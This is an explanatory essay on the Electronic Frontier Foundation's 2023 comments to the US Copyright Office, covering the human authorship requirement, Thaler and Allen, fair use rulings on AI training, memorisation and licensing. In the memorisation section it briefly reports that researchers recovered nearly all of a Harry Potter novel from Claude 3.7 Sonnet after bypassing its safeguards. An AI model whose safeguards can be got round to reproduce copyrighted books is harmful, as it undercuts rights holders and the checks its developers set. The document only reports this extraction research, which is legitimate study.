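# The Electronic Frontier Foundation's 2023 comments to the US Copyright Office on AI and authorship

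## The Copyright Office's inquiry and the rule that an author must be human

On 30 October 2023 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US nonprofit that defends civil liberties in digital technology, sent the US Copyright Office seven pages of comments on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code from a user's instructions. EFF describes its aim in copyright as a just balance between professional creators and innovators on one side and the public on the other. Kit Walsh, then its director of AI and access-to-knowledge legal projects, signed the comments. Two months earlier, the Office had opened a study of AI and copyright and asked the public 34 numbered questions, many with sub-questions. *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2023) answers 21 of these questions and sub-questions. Eleven concern the training of AI on copyrighted works, and most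 of the rest deal with infringing output and with new rights over a person's likeness or style. EFF answered none of the four questions on whether AI output can have copyright and who its author would be. It said only, in reply to a question about new legislation, that existing law was flexible enough to deal with AI authorship.

### What copyright protects

US copyright covers "original works of authorship" from the moment someone fixes them in a lasting form, such as on paper or a hard drive, and the author doesn't have to apply for it. Protection usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. During that time, the owner has the exclusive right to copy the work and to make derivative works, such as a sequel, a translation or a film version.

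Originality is a low bar. The author must have made the work independently, and it must show a little creativity. Hard work alone does not count. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court denied protection to the alphabetical listings in a telephone directory despite the effort of compiling them.

Copyright also protects only expression. A writer can own the particular sentences and scenes in a story about a detective who solves murders from an armchair, but not the idea of such a detective. Facts and the stock devices of a genre are also free for anyone to use. Since many infringers change what they copy, courts use a test of substantial similarity, which asks whether the later work takes enough protected expression from the earlier one to infringe.

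Even then the copying may be lawful under fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copied work, since creative works get stronger protection than factual ones; how much the copier took and how important that part was to the whole; and the effect of the use on the copied work's potential market or value.

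The current statute, the Copyright Act of 1976, does not define "author." The Copyright Office and the courts apply a human authorship requirement, under which US copyright protects only works with a human author.

### The Copyright Office and its questions

The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers works, writes rules for registration, and advises Congress. Congress makes copyright law and the courts interpret it, so a judge may disagree when the Office refuses an application because nobody can own the work. The Office's view still matters in practice because, under the Copyright Act, the owner of a US work generally cannot sue an infringer until the Office has registered the work or refused to. A certificate of registration can also serve as initial evidence that the copyright is valid.

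The U.S. Copyright Office opened its study on 30 August 2023 with a Notice of Inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, which traced the authorship problem back to 1965. In the annual report for that year, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, wrote that the crucial question was whether a human had basically made the work, with the computer as "an assisting instrument", or whether a machine had conceived and executed it. Barbara Ringer, then head of the division that examines applications, pointed out that a manuscript does not lose copyright because its author used a typewriter.

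In February 2023 the Office applied the rule to AI-generated pictures in its decision on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel whose author wrote the text herself and made the pictures with Midjourney, an image generator. The Office accepted her copyright claim to the text and to the selection and arrangement of text and pictures, but rejected her claim to the pictures themselves because she had too little creative control over them.

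About three weeks later, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) set out the same approach for all applicants. The Office will not register material if a machine produced what the Office calls the traditional elements of authorship. A person's creative selection or arrangement of AI material can qualify, but the applicant must disclose any AI material that is more than trivial. Prompts, the instructions a user gives the system, are the difficult part. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Makes AI Authorship Policy Official* (2023) quotes the Office's view that "users do not exercise ultimate creative control over how such systems interpret prompts". The Office limited this claim to the technology available in early 2023, so a system that gave users closer control could lead to a different answer without any change in the law.

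By August, the Office regarded the rule as clear and wanted to know its limits. Questions 18 to 21 of the Notice cover copyrightability. In question 18, the Office asked whether a person who uses a generative AI system should ever count as the author of the output, and whether choosing the training material or writing a series of prompts would be enough. In question 19, it asked whether Congress needed to revise the Act. Question 20 was about policy. The Office asked whether AI output needs legal protection to encourage the technology, or whether the existing copyright in the software gives developers enough incentive. It also asked whether protection, if desirable, should be copyright or a separate right. In question 21, it asked whether the Constitution, which lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "Authors", permits protection for AI-generated material. The Office said it did not expect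 everyone to answer every question, so EFF was free to skip these.

The Copyright Office originally set deadlines of 18 October for comments and 15 November for replies. In September it moved them to 30 October and 29 November (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023), and it later extended the reply deadline to 6 December (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023). EFF filed on 30 October, the last day for initial comments. The Office had received more than 10,000 comments by December, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Study* web page. About half of them addressed copyrightability, according to its 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*.

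### Thaler v. Perlmutter

The outcome of the case that tested the human authorship requirement depended largely on how Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, filled out his application to register an image. A generative AI system that he built and calls the Creativity Machine produced the image, which he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed the Creativity Machine as the author, described the work as "created autonomously by machine", and claimed the copyright for himself because he owned the machine.

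The Office refused the application in August 2019 and again in March 2020, and its Review Board issued the final refusal in February 2022. Thaler agreed that the image lacked "traditional human authorship" but argued that requiring it had no basis in the statute and was unconstitutional. As a fallback, he invoked the work-made-for-hire rule, under which an employer counts as the author of what an employee creates. The Board replied that he had no contract with the machine.

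Thaler then sued the Office and Shira Perlmutter, the Register. On 18 August 2023, twelve days before the Notice of Inquiry, District Judge Beryl Howell (2023) ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". She relied on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, an 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. The defendant had argued that a camera merely records what is in front of it. The Court upheld the copyright because the photographer had first formed a mental picture and then posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light. Howell reasoned that photographs qualified because of this human control. She also cited two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The first protected a book that its publishers attributed to celestial beings, but only because people had chosen the questions and arranged the answers.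 The second held that a macaque could not sue over photographs it had taken of itself.

Thaler changed his account in court, telling Judge Howell that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". She would not consider this claim because a court reviewing an agency's decision looks at the record the agency had, and in that record Thaler had said that he played no part in creating the work.

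The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, affirmed on 18 March 2025. Writing for the three-judge panel in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Patricia Millett (2025) based her argument on the wording of the Act. Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to hold property. The copyright term depends on the author's lifespan, and certain rights pass at death to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren. A transfer needs the owner's signature. The Act protects unpublished works regardless of the author's "nationality or domicile", and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Machines have no heirs, signatures, nationality or intentions. Where the Act mentions machines, they are tools that somebody owns, maintains and repairs.

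Millett acknowledged that none of these points would settle the matter alone. Many authors have no children, for example, and married women in the nineteenth century could legally be authors even while other laws barred them from owning their copyrights. She argued that the provisions taken together make sense only if an author is human. She also noted that the Office wrote this requirement into its registration manual in 1973, and that a commission Congress had set up to study computers and copyright concluded in 1978 that a computer is "an inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter. The commission's report came too late to guide Congress in 1976, but Millett took it as a fair record of what people had thought then.

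Millett decided only what the case required. She did not rule on the Office's argument that the Constitution itself requires a human author, or on how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI. She wrote that disputes over how much is enough were "neither here nor there" because Thaler had named a machine as the sole author. She also did not decide whether Thaler could claim authorship himself for having made and used the machine, because Howell had found that he gave up that argument in proceedings before the Office, and he did not properly contest her finding on appeal. Millett's description of an eligible author, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", covers both developers and users, and she did not choose between them.

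### The arguments put to the Supreme Court

Thaler asked the Supreme Court to take the case in October 2025. Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues made the fullest argument on his side in *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, submitted by 14 professors, researchers and attorneys who were not parties to the case. They started from the purpose of copyright, which is to get more works made. Someone may spend heavily on building a system, curating its data and directing what it does. They argued that if nobody owns the output, anyone can copy it, and the investment will shrink or go abroad.

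They also argued that the law already accepts authors who are not human. A corporation counts as the author of what its employees make, even though it has no widow or natural lifespan, and a court could treat an AI system like an employee and give the copyright to its user or owner. They added that copyright has never required a creator to predict the result. It protects improvised jazz and wildlife photography, so the unpredictability of an AI tool should not disqualify the person using it. They also cited foreign law. In Britain, Ireland, New Zealand, India, South Africa and Hong Kong, copyright in a computer-generated work goes to the person who made the arrangements for it, and in November 2023 a Beijing court protected an AI image because of the user's prompting.

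The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, filed in January 2026, replied to Thaler but also addressed several of the professors' points. The government argued that corporate authorship starts with either an employee or a signed agreement, and that a machine can't be an employee or a party to a contract. It also said that nobody in the photography cases Thaler cited had tried to register a work with the camera as its sole author. On incentives, it said the Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material between March 2023 and January 2025, and that the number was still growing.

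That last figure weakens the professors' claim in their brief that there appeared to be no US case of protection for a work made using AI. They were also wrong to say that the D.C. Circuit had deferred to the Office. Millett said that the court was exercising its own judgment, and she used the Office's old practice as evidence of what Congress meant in 1976. The foreign examples help Thaler less than they seem to. The British rule and similar rules elsewhere are statutes, which fits Millett's view that Congress should decide on such a change, and the Beijing court credited a human.

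The point about predictability is harder to dismiss. The government did not really answer it, but said that the case raised no question about how much a human must contribute. That was correct on Thaler's record, because the argument helps a user who claims to be the author, and Thaler had told the Office that he contributed nothing. The argument is much more relevant to *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a Colorado lawsuit that the professors also cite. The applicant in that case says he used more than 600 prompts to get the image he wanted, and the Office still refused to register it.

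The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case on 2 March 2026, according to the docket on SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* page, and gave no reasons. Such a refusal leaves the lower court's judgment in place without ruling on who was right, so Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, goes too far in treating it as agreement with the government. Millett's decision stands, and an applicant who names a machine as sole author can expect to lose. But someone who names herself and can show what she did with the machine can still argue that she is the author, which is the issue raised in question 18.

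## Who EFF says is the author of AI output

EFF's 2023 comments contain a single sentence on whether AI output can have copyright. Responding to Question 5, about new legislation, EFF said existing law is "sufficiently flexible to evaluate the copyrightability and infringement questions" that generative AI raises. It added that several district courts were considering these questions and would soon provide more guidance. One court had already done so on copyrightability ten weeks earlier, when Judge Howell decided *Thaler v. Perlmutter* using the existing statute and older cases, which is the kind of flexibility EFF was describing. EFF did not cite her ruling or take part in the appeals. Thaler's lawyers list three briefs from outsiders, none of them from EFF.

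Elsewhere in its answers, EFF hints at a view of authorship by treating the user as the person acting and the system as an instrument. In its argument for fair use, it wrote that people can use a model for "conveying messages devised by users", and it would hold users responsible for infringement if they deliberately prompt for a copy of someone's work. This falls short of calling the user an author, since a person can convey a message without having written it, as when they pick out a birthday card.

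### The 2020 comments to the Patent and Trademark Office

EFF had given a much fuller answer in January 2020, when the US Patent and Trademark Office asked for comments on AI and intellectual property. In *USPTO Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, Walsh (2020) wrote that a work to which no human contributes any expression is in the public domain, so anyone can copy it. But Walsh doubted that such a work would exist in practice, because people intervene in every AI process. A work would lack copyright only if it involved no human creativity, "not even in the creative selection of rules to be followed by a machine". On this view, the people who design a system could be authors of what it produces.

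A real case had already raised the hypothetical, though Walsh could not see what case would. Thaler applied in 2018 to register an image made by his machine, and the Copyright Office refused him five months before Walsh wrote.

Walsh cited *Bridgeman v. Corel*, a 1998 decision about photographs of old paintings, for the public-domain rule. The court held that a photograph that faithfully reproduces a public-domain painting is not original enough for its own copyright. Walsh attributed the decision to the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, but it came from the federal district court in Manhattan and does not bind other courts. It also supports the rule only indirectly, because Bridgeman's photographs had a human photographer, whose skill was not enough without some creative choice. It is reasonable to infer from this that nobody gets a copyright when no person is involved, but the court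 did not have to decide that.

Walsh also cited "There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work", an article by the law professor James Grimmelmann. Grimmelmann argued that calling a computer an author serves no purpose, because a person would end up owning the copyright anyway, and that works made with computers pose no new kind of problem. Walsh used the article to support the claim that deciding which of the people involved is the author doesn't require a new copyright law.

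Walsh named three groups of potential authors: people who wrote the works in the training data, people who made creative choices in training the system, and people who made creative choices about what to feed into the finished model. If someone in the last group feeds in another person's copyrighted work, that other person is a fourth candidate. In Walsh's view, the trained model probably has no copyright because it is a factual analysis of patterns in the data.

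### Working through Talk to Transformer

Walsh's example was Talk to Transformer, a website where a visitor entered the beginning of a text and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continued it. OpenAI's researchers had trained GPT-2 on millions of web pages, chosen because Reddit users had voted for links to them. The company Hugging Face released software to run the model, and Adam King adapted it for the site. Walsh's sample prompt was "The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) is the federal agency for". The site added about a hundred words, which began with a garbled definition of a patent, moved on to tips for protecting a trademark, and stopped mid-sentence.

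Walsh did not say who the author of that passage was, but the scheme can be applied to it. If GPT-2 had learned from only a few pages and reproduced one of them, the writer of that page would be the only author, and the output would probably infringe unless fair use protected it. If the system changed the page enough to make a derivative work, the original writer would keep the rights in the page and later contributors would own what they had added. They could all be joint authors if they had worked together closely enough. Walsh thought that if the system had learned from millions of pages, its output was far less likely to match any one of them closely, so the writers of those pages would usually not count as authors.

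A visitor who selects a ready-made prompt and makes no creative choice is not an author. The developers are the sole authors if they made creative contributions, and otherwise there is no copyright. Walsh left open whether GPT-2's developers made such contributions. Picking pages by Reddit votes and adjusting settings until a model predicts text well looks more like engineering than expression, so it seems more likely that they did not.

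A visitor who writes the prompt may also be an author. For the visitor to be the sole author, Walsh requires the choice of input to be "overwhelmingly the determining factor in the ultimate output". If the result also strongly reflects the trainers' creative choices, the trainers and the visitor may be joint authors. Someone who pasted in a ten-page story and let the site finish the last sentence would easily meet the condition for sole authorship. Walsh's thirteen words probably would not, because they set the subject but hardly any of the wording that followed.

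If the trainers' creative choices don't show in the passage either, the public-domain rule should apply to everything the machine added. Walsh did not discuss this combination, though it must be common. The joint-authorship branch has a different problem, because US law requires joint authors to intend to merge their contributions, and OpenAI's researchers had never heard of the people typing into King's website. If a court overlooked this, the researchers or their employer would also co-own whatever visitors produced, an odd result for EFF, which wants users to be free to express themselves. Walsh said only that the inquiry would depend on the facts and that existing law could handle it.

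### The Writers Guild's proposal

In April 2023, EFF praised a plan by the Writers Guild of America West that relied on AI scripts having no copyright. The Guild, a screenwriters' union, was renegotiating the agreement that sets minimum pay and credits for film and television writers. It proposed that AI material could not replace a human writer or serve as source material for an adaptation, although writers could use it for research, as they might use Wikipedia. The Guild also held that AI output was not copyrightable. Under this plan, a studio that used an AI script would have no credited author and no copyright, so it would have to pay a writer to keep control of the script. EFF called the lack of an author and copyright "a major poison pill" for companies that closely protect their rights.

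EFF admired this as a labour strategy. It attributed the legal opinion to the Guild without adopting it, and thought the Guild was wrong to describe AI output as a mosaic of the training data. EFF later told the Copyright Office that labour markets need "broader and more flexible tools than copyright law". Its praise for the Guild is consistent with that statement, because the Guild was bargaining over a contract and did not need Congress to change anything.

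Walsh's scheme would weaken this deterrent, however. A studio could have an employee write long, detailed prompts, argue that these determined the script, and claim the copyright as the employer. The Guild's terms would still bind the studio, but it would be certain to lose the copyright only if prompts could never make anyone an author. The Copyright Office has come much closer to that position than EFF has.

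### What the Copyright Office decided about prompts

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office agreed with EFF that existing law can settle these questions and that purely machine-made material has no copyright. The Office found that the vast majority of commenters shared both views. Like Walsh, it wanted to judge each case on its facts.

The Copyright Office disagreed with Walsh about users who only write prompts. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give the user enough control to be the author. Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, quotes its reason, that prompts "function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas". A detailed prompt may contain expression the user wants, but the user can't control how the system processes it. The Office illustrated this with a prompt for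 a picture of a cat in a robe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the image included things the prompt had specified, but the system had supplied the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and an out-of-place human hand. The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes the user the author. Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says* gives another of the Office's reasons, that many systems give different results when a user repeats a prompt.

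Users can still get copyright in other ways. People keep the rights in their own work if it remains perceptible in the output, so a poet who pasted a poem into Talk to Transformer would own the lines that came through. Walsh's scheme gives the same result. The Office also accepts creative arrangement and modification of AI material as grounds for copyright, which would help the maker of Neuralwheel, a deck of storytelling cards that Walsh gave as an example of something made with the site.

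The remaining difference between Walsh and the Office is partly about the legal standard. Walsh looked at how far the user's creative choices determined the output, while the Office looks for control over the output's expressive elements. The word "cat" in a prompt may do more than anything else to determine what a picture shows, but it leaves all the expression to the machine. The Office doesn't count it toward authorship because a cat is only an idea. Walsh's standard could allow more, although "overwhelmingly" sets a high threshold. They also differ on the facts. Walsh thought a user's input might determine nearly everything in the output, but the Office found that it doesn't with current systems.

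If Thaler's application is accurate, both standards put his image in the public domain. He said the machine had worked autonomously, which would mean that no human contributed to the image.

Thaler built the Creativity Machine and later said he had given it instructions. Under Walsh's scheme, this could make him the sole author, as developer, user or both, if his choices were creative and showed in the picture. The Copyright Office would want evidence that those choices controlled the picture's expressive elements. IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025) reports that the professors supporting Thaler treated his design and training of the system as work that the law had found inadequate. But the courts never weighed that work, because they held that he had given up the argument.

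### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen used Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. When he applied to register the picture that September, he named himself as the sole author and didn't mention AI, but the Copyright Office knew from news coverage that he had used Midjourney.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Allen worked. He entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned four images, and he chose one and had the system generate variations on it. Once he had an image he considered acceptable, he retouched it in Photoshop and increased its resolution with other software. He would not show the Office his prompts, saying that this might be like explaining a magic trick, and described only the kinds of detail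 they covered, such as the scene, tone, colours, composition and period style.

The Office offered to register his own changes if he disclaimed the image Midjourney had generated. He declined, lost two requests for reconsideration, and sued in federal district court in Colorado in September 2024.

In August 2025 Allen asked the court to rule for him without a trial. He compared Midjourney to a camera and cited *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, a case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde, to argue that an author may use a machine to carry out an idea. According to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), he said he had spent more than 100 hours on prompts, selection and editing. In the motion, quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he also argued that the picture easily met the low standard of originality because it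 "literally won a state art competition".

He added that chance doesn't rule out authorship, citing *Alfred Bell v. Catalda*, a 1951 appeals court decision about engravings of old paintings. The judges remarked that if a clap of thunder startles a copyist into making a variation, the copyist can adopt it and claim copyright.

In its January 2026 reply, the U.S. Copyright Office objected that most of the expression in the picture wasn't Allen's. It said that effort doesn't count and that it had never called the picture unoriginal. It agreed that authors can use machines or have other people do the physical work, but only if the helper just transcribes what the author has already expressed. A man who gave a printer detailed directions for combining maps could be an author, but a builder who gave a designer a thumbnail sketch and approved the finished floor plan was not.

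The Office argued that Midjourney was more like the designer, pointing out that the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" had produced twelve quite different pitchers. According to Midjourney's instructions, the system would randomize whatever users left out, and asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. Sarony had posed Wilde and arranged the light, whereas Allen did not claim to have specified even the number of people in his picture. On the thunderclap, the Office said that a copyist can adopt his own accident but not expression that came from elsewhere. Allen conceded that choosing a shell on a beach may not make it yours.

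The Office has the better case on the unedited image, mainly because of this evidence about how Midjourney worked in 2022. The comparison with commissioned work is weaker than it looks. In the cases the Office cites, the person with the idea lost to someone else who had drawn the plans or written the code. Allen has no such rival, so if he loses, the unedited image enters the public domain. This removes one of the reasons courts had for ruling against people in his position, though it doesn't make him the image's author.

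Allen's selection among hundreds of images also deserves more attention than the Office gave it. A wildlife photographer keeps only a few of her frames too, but she chose where to stand and when to press the shutter for every frame she took. Allen had no comparable control over the images he was choosing from.

Walsh's scheme would probably not give Allen copyright in the unedited image either. If one prompt can produce twelve different pitchers, it is hard to call the prompt overwhelmingly the determining factor. Walsh also considered only choices of inputs and settings, and much of Allen's work was choosing among outputs. Allen might have a stronger claim as a joint author with Midjourney's developers, but he claims to be the only author, and the problem of intent would remain. Under either approach, he could own the copyright in his Photoshop changes if they were creative enough.

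The ruling may not settle much about prompts in general. The judge is reviewing the Office's decision on the record the Office had, which doesn't include Allen's prompts. The judge could find that Allen failed to prove control without deciding whether a user with better documentation could prove it. The Office also asks the court to defer to its findings of fact, and argues that even if Allen wins, the court can only send the application back for reconsideration. It says the case does not concern the models released since early 2025 that let users edit an image step by step. Nothing in the record suggests that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th, whereas a user who can change one sleeve and keep everything else has a much better claim to control.

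Allen filed his last brief on 27 February 2026. Romano Law described the case as undecided on 7 July, and Mealey's (2026), a legal news service, does not list it among copyright rulings from 15 September to 12 November. Another court may decide the question in a private dispute, without reviewing a Copyright Office decision. Copyhype (2026), a copyright blog, reports that two game companies sued a French talent agency in California in November 2025 over the "Italian Brainrot" characters, AI-generated memes that the companies had used in a video game. The companies want the court to rule on the agency's claim to copyright in the characters.

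## Why EFF opposed requiring permission to train AI

EFF's 2023 answers on training together make one argument: a developer should not need the owners' permission to train a model on copyrighted works.

A developer first builds a dataset by copying works, for instance from the web. Software then compares the works and stores information about the patterns it finds, and that stored information is the model. EFF accepted that the first step may involve the owner's exclusive right to copy, but called it "likely to be a fair use in most circumstances". Much of what a model learns belongs to nobody, such as the fact that limes are green or cats have four legs, or a plot twist common to a whole genre. EFF reasoned that a search for what many works have in common will mostly find the parts least likely to be original. A model also helps people make new things, and EFF cited *Google v. Oracle*, a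 2021 Supreme Court decision that allowed Google to copy parts of a programming interface so that programmers could write new software for phones.

The Copyright Office asked whether AI training should require copyright owners to opt in or let them opt out. EFF replied that nobody can opt out of fair use, because a fair use needs no permission. The Office also asked whether market harm means harm to one work, to an author's whole output, or to a class of works. EFF pointed to the statute, which refers to the market for "the copyrighted work".

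EFF added that nobody could ask every owner for permission, because copyright is automatic and even amateur snapshots and forum posts that were never for sale have owners. If the law required permission, only companies with their own archives, or the money to buy access to one, could train a model. EFF expected this to lead to higher prices, worse service and less variety in what people could make.

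### Whether training copies expression

The Association of American Publishers' *Reply Comments* (2023) quote EFF's passage about limes and cats alongside similar statements from AI companies, and reject them all. The publishers argue that a language model takes in an author's choice and order of words, which is what copyright protects. They cite hallucinations, the false statements that models produce, as evidence that models do not grasp facts or ideas. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that developers seek out creative works because the expression is valuable. It says a developer who wanted only syntax wouldn't need so many books, since spelling and grammar checkers learned the rules of language from far less text.

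The publishers overstate their case, because a model that had absorbed only particular authors' wording could hardly answer a new question in a sentence none of them wrote. But EFF picked easy examples, such as the fact that cats have four legs. The habits that make one novelist's dialogue better than another's fall somewhere between common technique and protected expression.

The legal dispute is mostly about purpose, since EFF conceded that developers copy whole works. The Copyright Alliance said courts should consider the ultimate purpose of the copying. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, a 2003 case that supporters of AI training often cite, a search engine copied photographs and shrunk them to thumbnails. The Ninth Circuit found fair use because the thumbnails helped people find images and did not replace the photographs as art. The Alliance argued that an image generator, by contrast, copies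 pictures to make more pictures.

The Alliance also insisted that fair use has no categorical exception for AI, and listed EFF among those who claimed one. That was unfair, because EFF had written "most circumstances". But EFF didn't say which circumstances it was excluding, and it didn't answer the Office's question about fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a narrower set of works. The idea that a model learns patterns shared by a large collection fits much less well when the training works are one novelist's books.

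### Bartz, Kadrey and market dilution

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other on whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, Judge William Alsup called training a language model "quintessentially transformative" and held that it was fair use. He did not excuse Anthropic's downloading of pirated books to build a permanent library, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

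EFF's 2023 comments did not discuss pirated sources, although the publishers raised them that December, citing a dataset of about 183,000 infringing books. EFF later praised Judge Alsup's ruling on training but disagreed with other parts of the decision. It argues that if the purpose is fair, so is the copying needed to achieve it, regardless of where the copy came from, much as a reporter may quote a politician's private papers even after getting them by deceit. That is a respectable reading of the older cases, but it is less persuasive here because Anthropic kept the books for longer than it needed to train on them.

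In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but mainly because the authors had brought so little evidence. He thought authors could often win by arguing market dilution, meaning that training harms them by flooding the market with competing works, even if those works don't infringe. Alsup had dismissed this worry by comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria replied that no schoolchild can produce countless books with almost no effort.

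The Copyright Office had backed the dilution theory a month earlier in a draft report on training, while admitting that the theory was uncharted territory. The Office expected some training to be fair use and some not. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs* calls the theory "novel and badly misguided".

EFF's 2023 answer does not by itself rebut the dilution argument. If AI romances cut the sales of a particular romance novel, that is an effect on the market for "the copyrighted work", as the statute requires. EFF (2026) argued in August that such a loss should not count because copyright "punishes infringement, not competition". It also accused the plaintiffs of speculating, and recalled the film industry's claim in the 1980s that video recorders would destroy the industry.

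EFF sets out its legal reasoning in *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in April to support Anthropic against music publishers who had sued over song lyrics. The brief relies on *Authors Guild v. Google*, a 2015 decision about a search tool that showed short extracts from books. A reader who finds a date in an extract may not buy the book, but the court did not count that lost sale because nobody owns the date. EFF argues that nobody owns a musical style either, so a song that borrows only the style does no harm that copyright recognizes.

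*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) makes the same argument about novels. Chamber of Progress is a tech-industry group, and many of its partners sell generative AI. If fans of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* books buy AI romances instead, Quinn may lose money, but she has no claim unless the new books are substantially similar to hers. Another example is the fantasy novelist Naomi Novik, who learned her craft by writing fan fiction and then published books that compete with the ones she learned from.

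This is a good account of what copyright has covered until now. The Novik example is open to Chhabria's objection about scale, since Novik is one writer. EFF is also inconsistent about users. The music publishers say that AI songs on Spotify shrink their share of a common royalty pool, and EFF replies that what third parties do with Claude, Anthropic's model, is irrelevant to the analysis. Yet in the same brief EFF defends training by describing what users make with AI, such as a portrait of the novelist Octavia Butler shown at San Francisco's airport. It is hard to see why the analysis should include the portrait but exclude the songs.

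EFF's other point, that competition without copying isn't infringement, still holds despite this objection. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, adds that individual rights are poorly suited to a collective harm. Removing any one novel from the training data would not reduce the number of AI novels, so its author can't easily blame their number on the copying of her book.

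### Memorised works and who is liable for them

EFF regarded copying in a model's output as a rare fault. In April 2023 it calculated that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could not be storing all its training images. The model took up four gigabytes and its developers had used more than five billion images, which leaves less than one byte per image, while even a tiny image file needs thousands. The model might store a few images, mainly those that appeared many times in the dataset. EFF cited research in which the chance of getting a training image back was less than one in a million, even with a prompt written for that purpose. In its comments to the Office, EFF added that developers try to remove duplicates because they consider memorisation "a bug, not a feature". The Association of American Publishers quoted this phrase and replied that memorisation is inherent in generative models,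 so the law should require developers to prevent infringing output.

One byte per image is only an average, so a model could still hold some famous works in full. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that this happens with text. The largest models tested had not memorised most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost entirely. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial systems. By repeatedly asking for a continuation, the researchers recovered about 77% of the Harry Potter book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3. They recovered about 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of the book, but only after they had bypassed its safeguards.

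In August 2026 EFF and Chamber of Progress still described infringing output as unlikely. They cited new MIT research to argue that each training example matters less as the dataset grows. The research covered generated images, but the court case was about language models and books. EFF is right that infringing output is unlikely for a typical book, but wrong about some very famous books, whose copyright owners have the most reason to sue.

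The extraction experiments do support another of EFF's points, that getting a copy out of a model usually takes effort. EFF said a user who deliberately prompts for a copy should be liable, even if the original was never in the training data, because a determined user could steer a model to it anyway. It did not think a user who gets a copy by accident should be liable. It also said developers should rarely be liable for what users do, under the 1984 ruling in *Sony v. Universal*, which protected the makers of video recorders because people also used the machines lawfully. EFF did not say who, if anyone, would be liable for an accidental copy.

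The Copyright Alliance objected that Sony sold its recorders empty and had no control over them afterwards, whereas an AI company loads its system with other people's works and usually keeps running it. The Supreme Court has since strengthened EFF's position by holding in *Cox v. Sony* (2026) that a company is not liable for "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some customers will infringe. But Cox was an internet provider whose subscribers shared pirated music, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a developer infringes directly when its own model contains most of a novel.

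### Licensing and bargaining power

EFF's case that licensing can't work is strongest for the open web. Its April 2026 brief describes Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of more than 9.5 petabytes of web data. At least 64% of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used it, according to research that EFF cites. To license the archive, a developer would have to trace the owners of pages that the nonprofit copied more than a decade ago.

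In 2023 the Association of American Publishers pointed out that AI companies worth $80 billion or more were not struggling start-ups, and that music, books and news already had digital payment systems. The Copyright Alliance added that small royalties can add up and that a new standard lets photographers attach licence terms to an image file. A rich company can license a publisher's catalogue, but nobody can license every page on the web individually. As EFF says, a permission rule would hurt university labs and nonprofits more than the largest companies, although those companies would also save the most money if they didn't have to pay.

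The two sides were still arguing about this in October 2026, in the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York. The Copyright Alliance (2026) told the court that robust licensing markets for training exist. Sag replied that licensing at internet scale is impossible, and that deals to gain access or avoid a lawsuit do not prove there is a broader market.

Even a thriving market for training licences may not help copyright owners. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training fees as harm because they considered the reasoning circular, since every plaintiff loses the fee for the disputed use and could therefore show harm. Courts in New York may be less receptive to this argument. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), which the Alliance cites, the appeals court there counted lost licence fees because a workable market for photocopying licences already existed.

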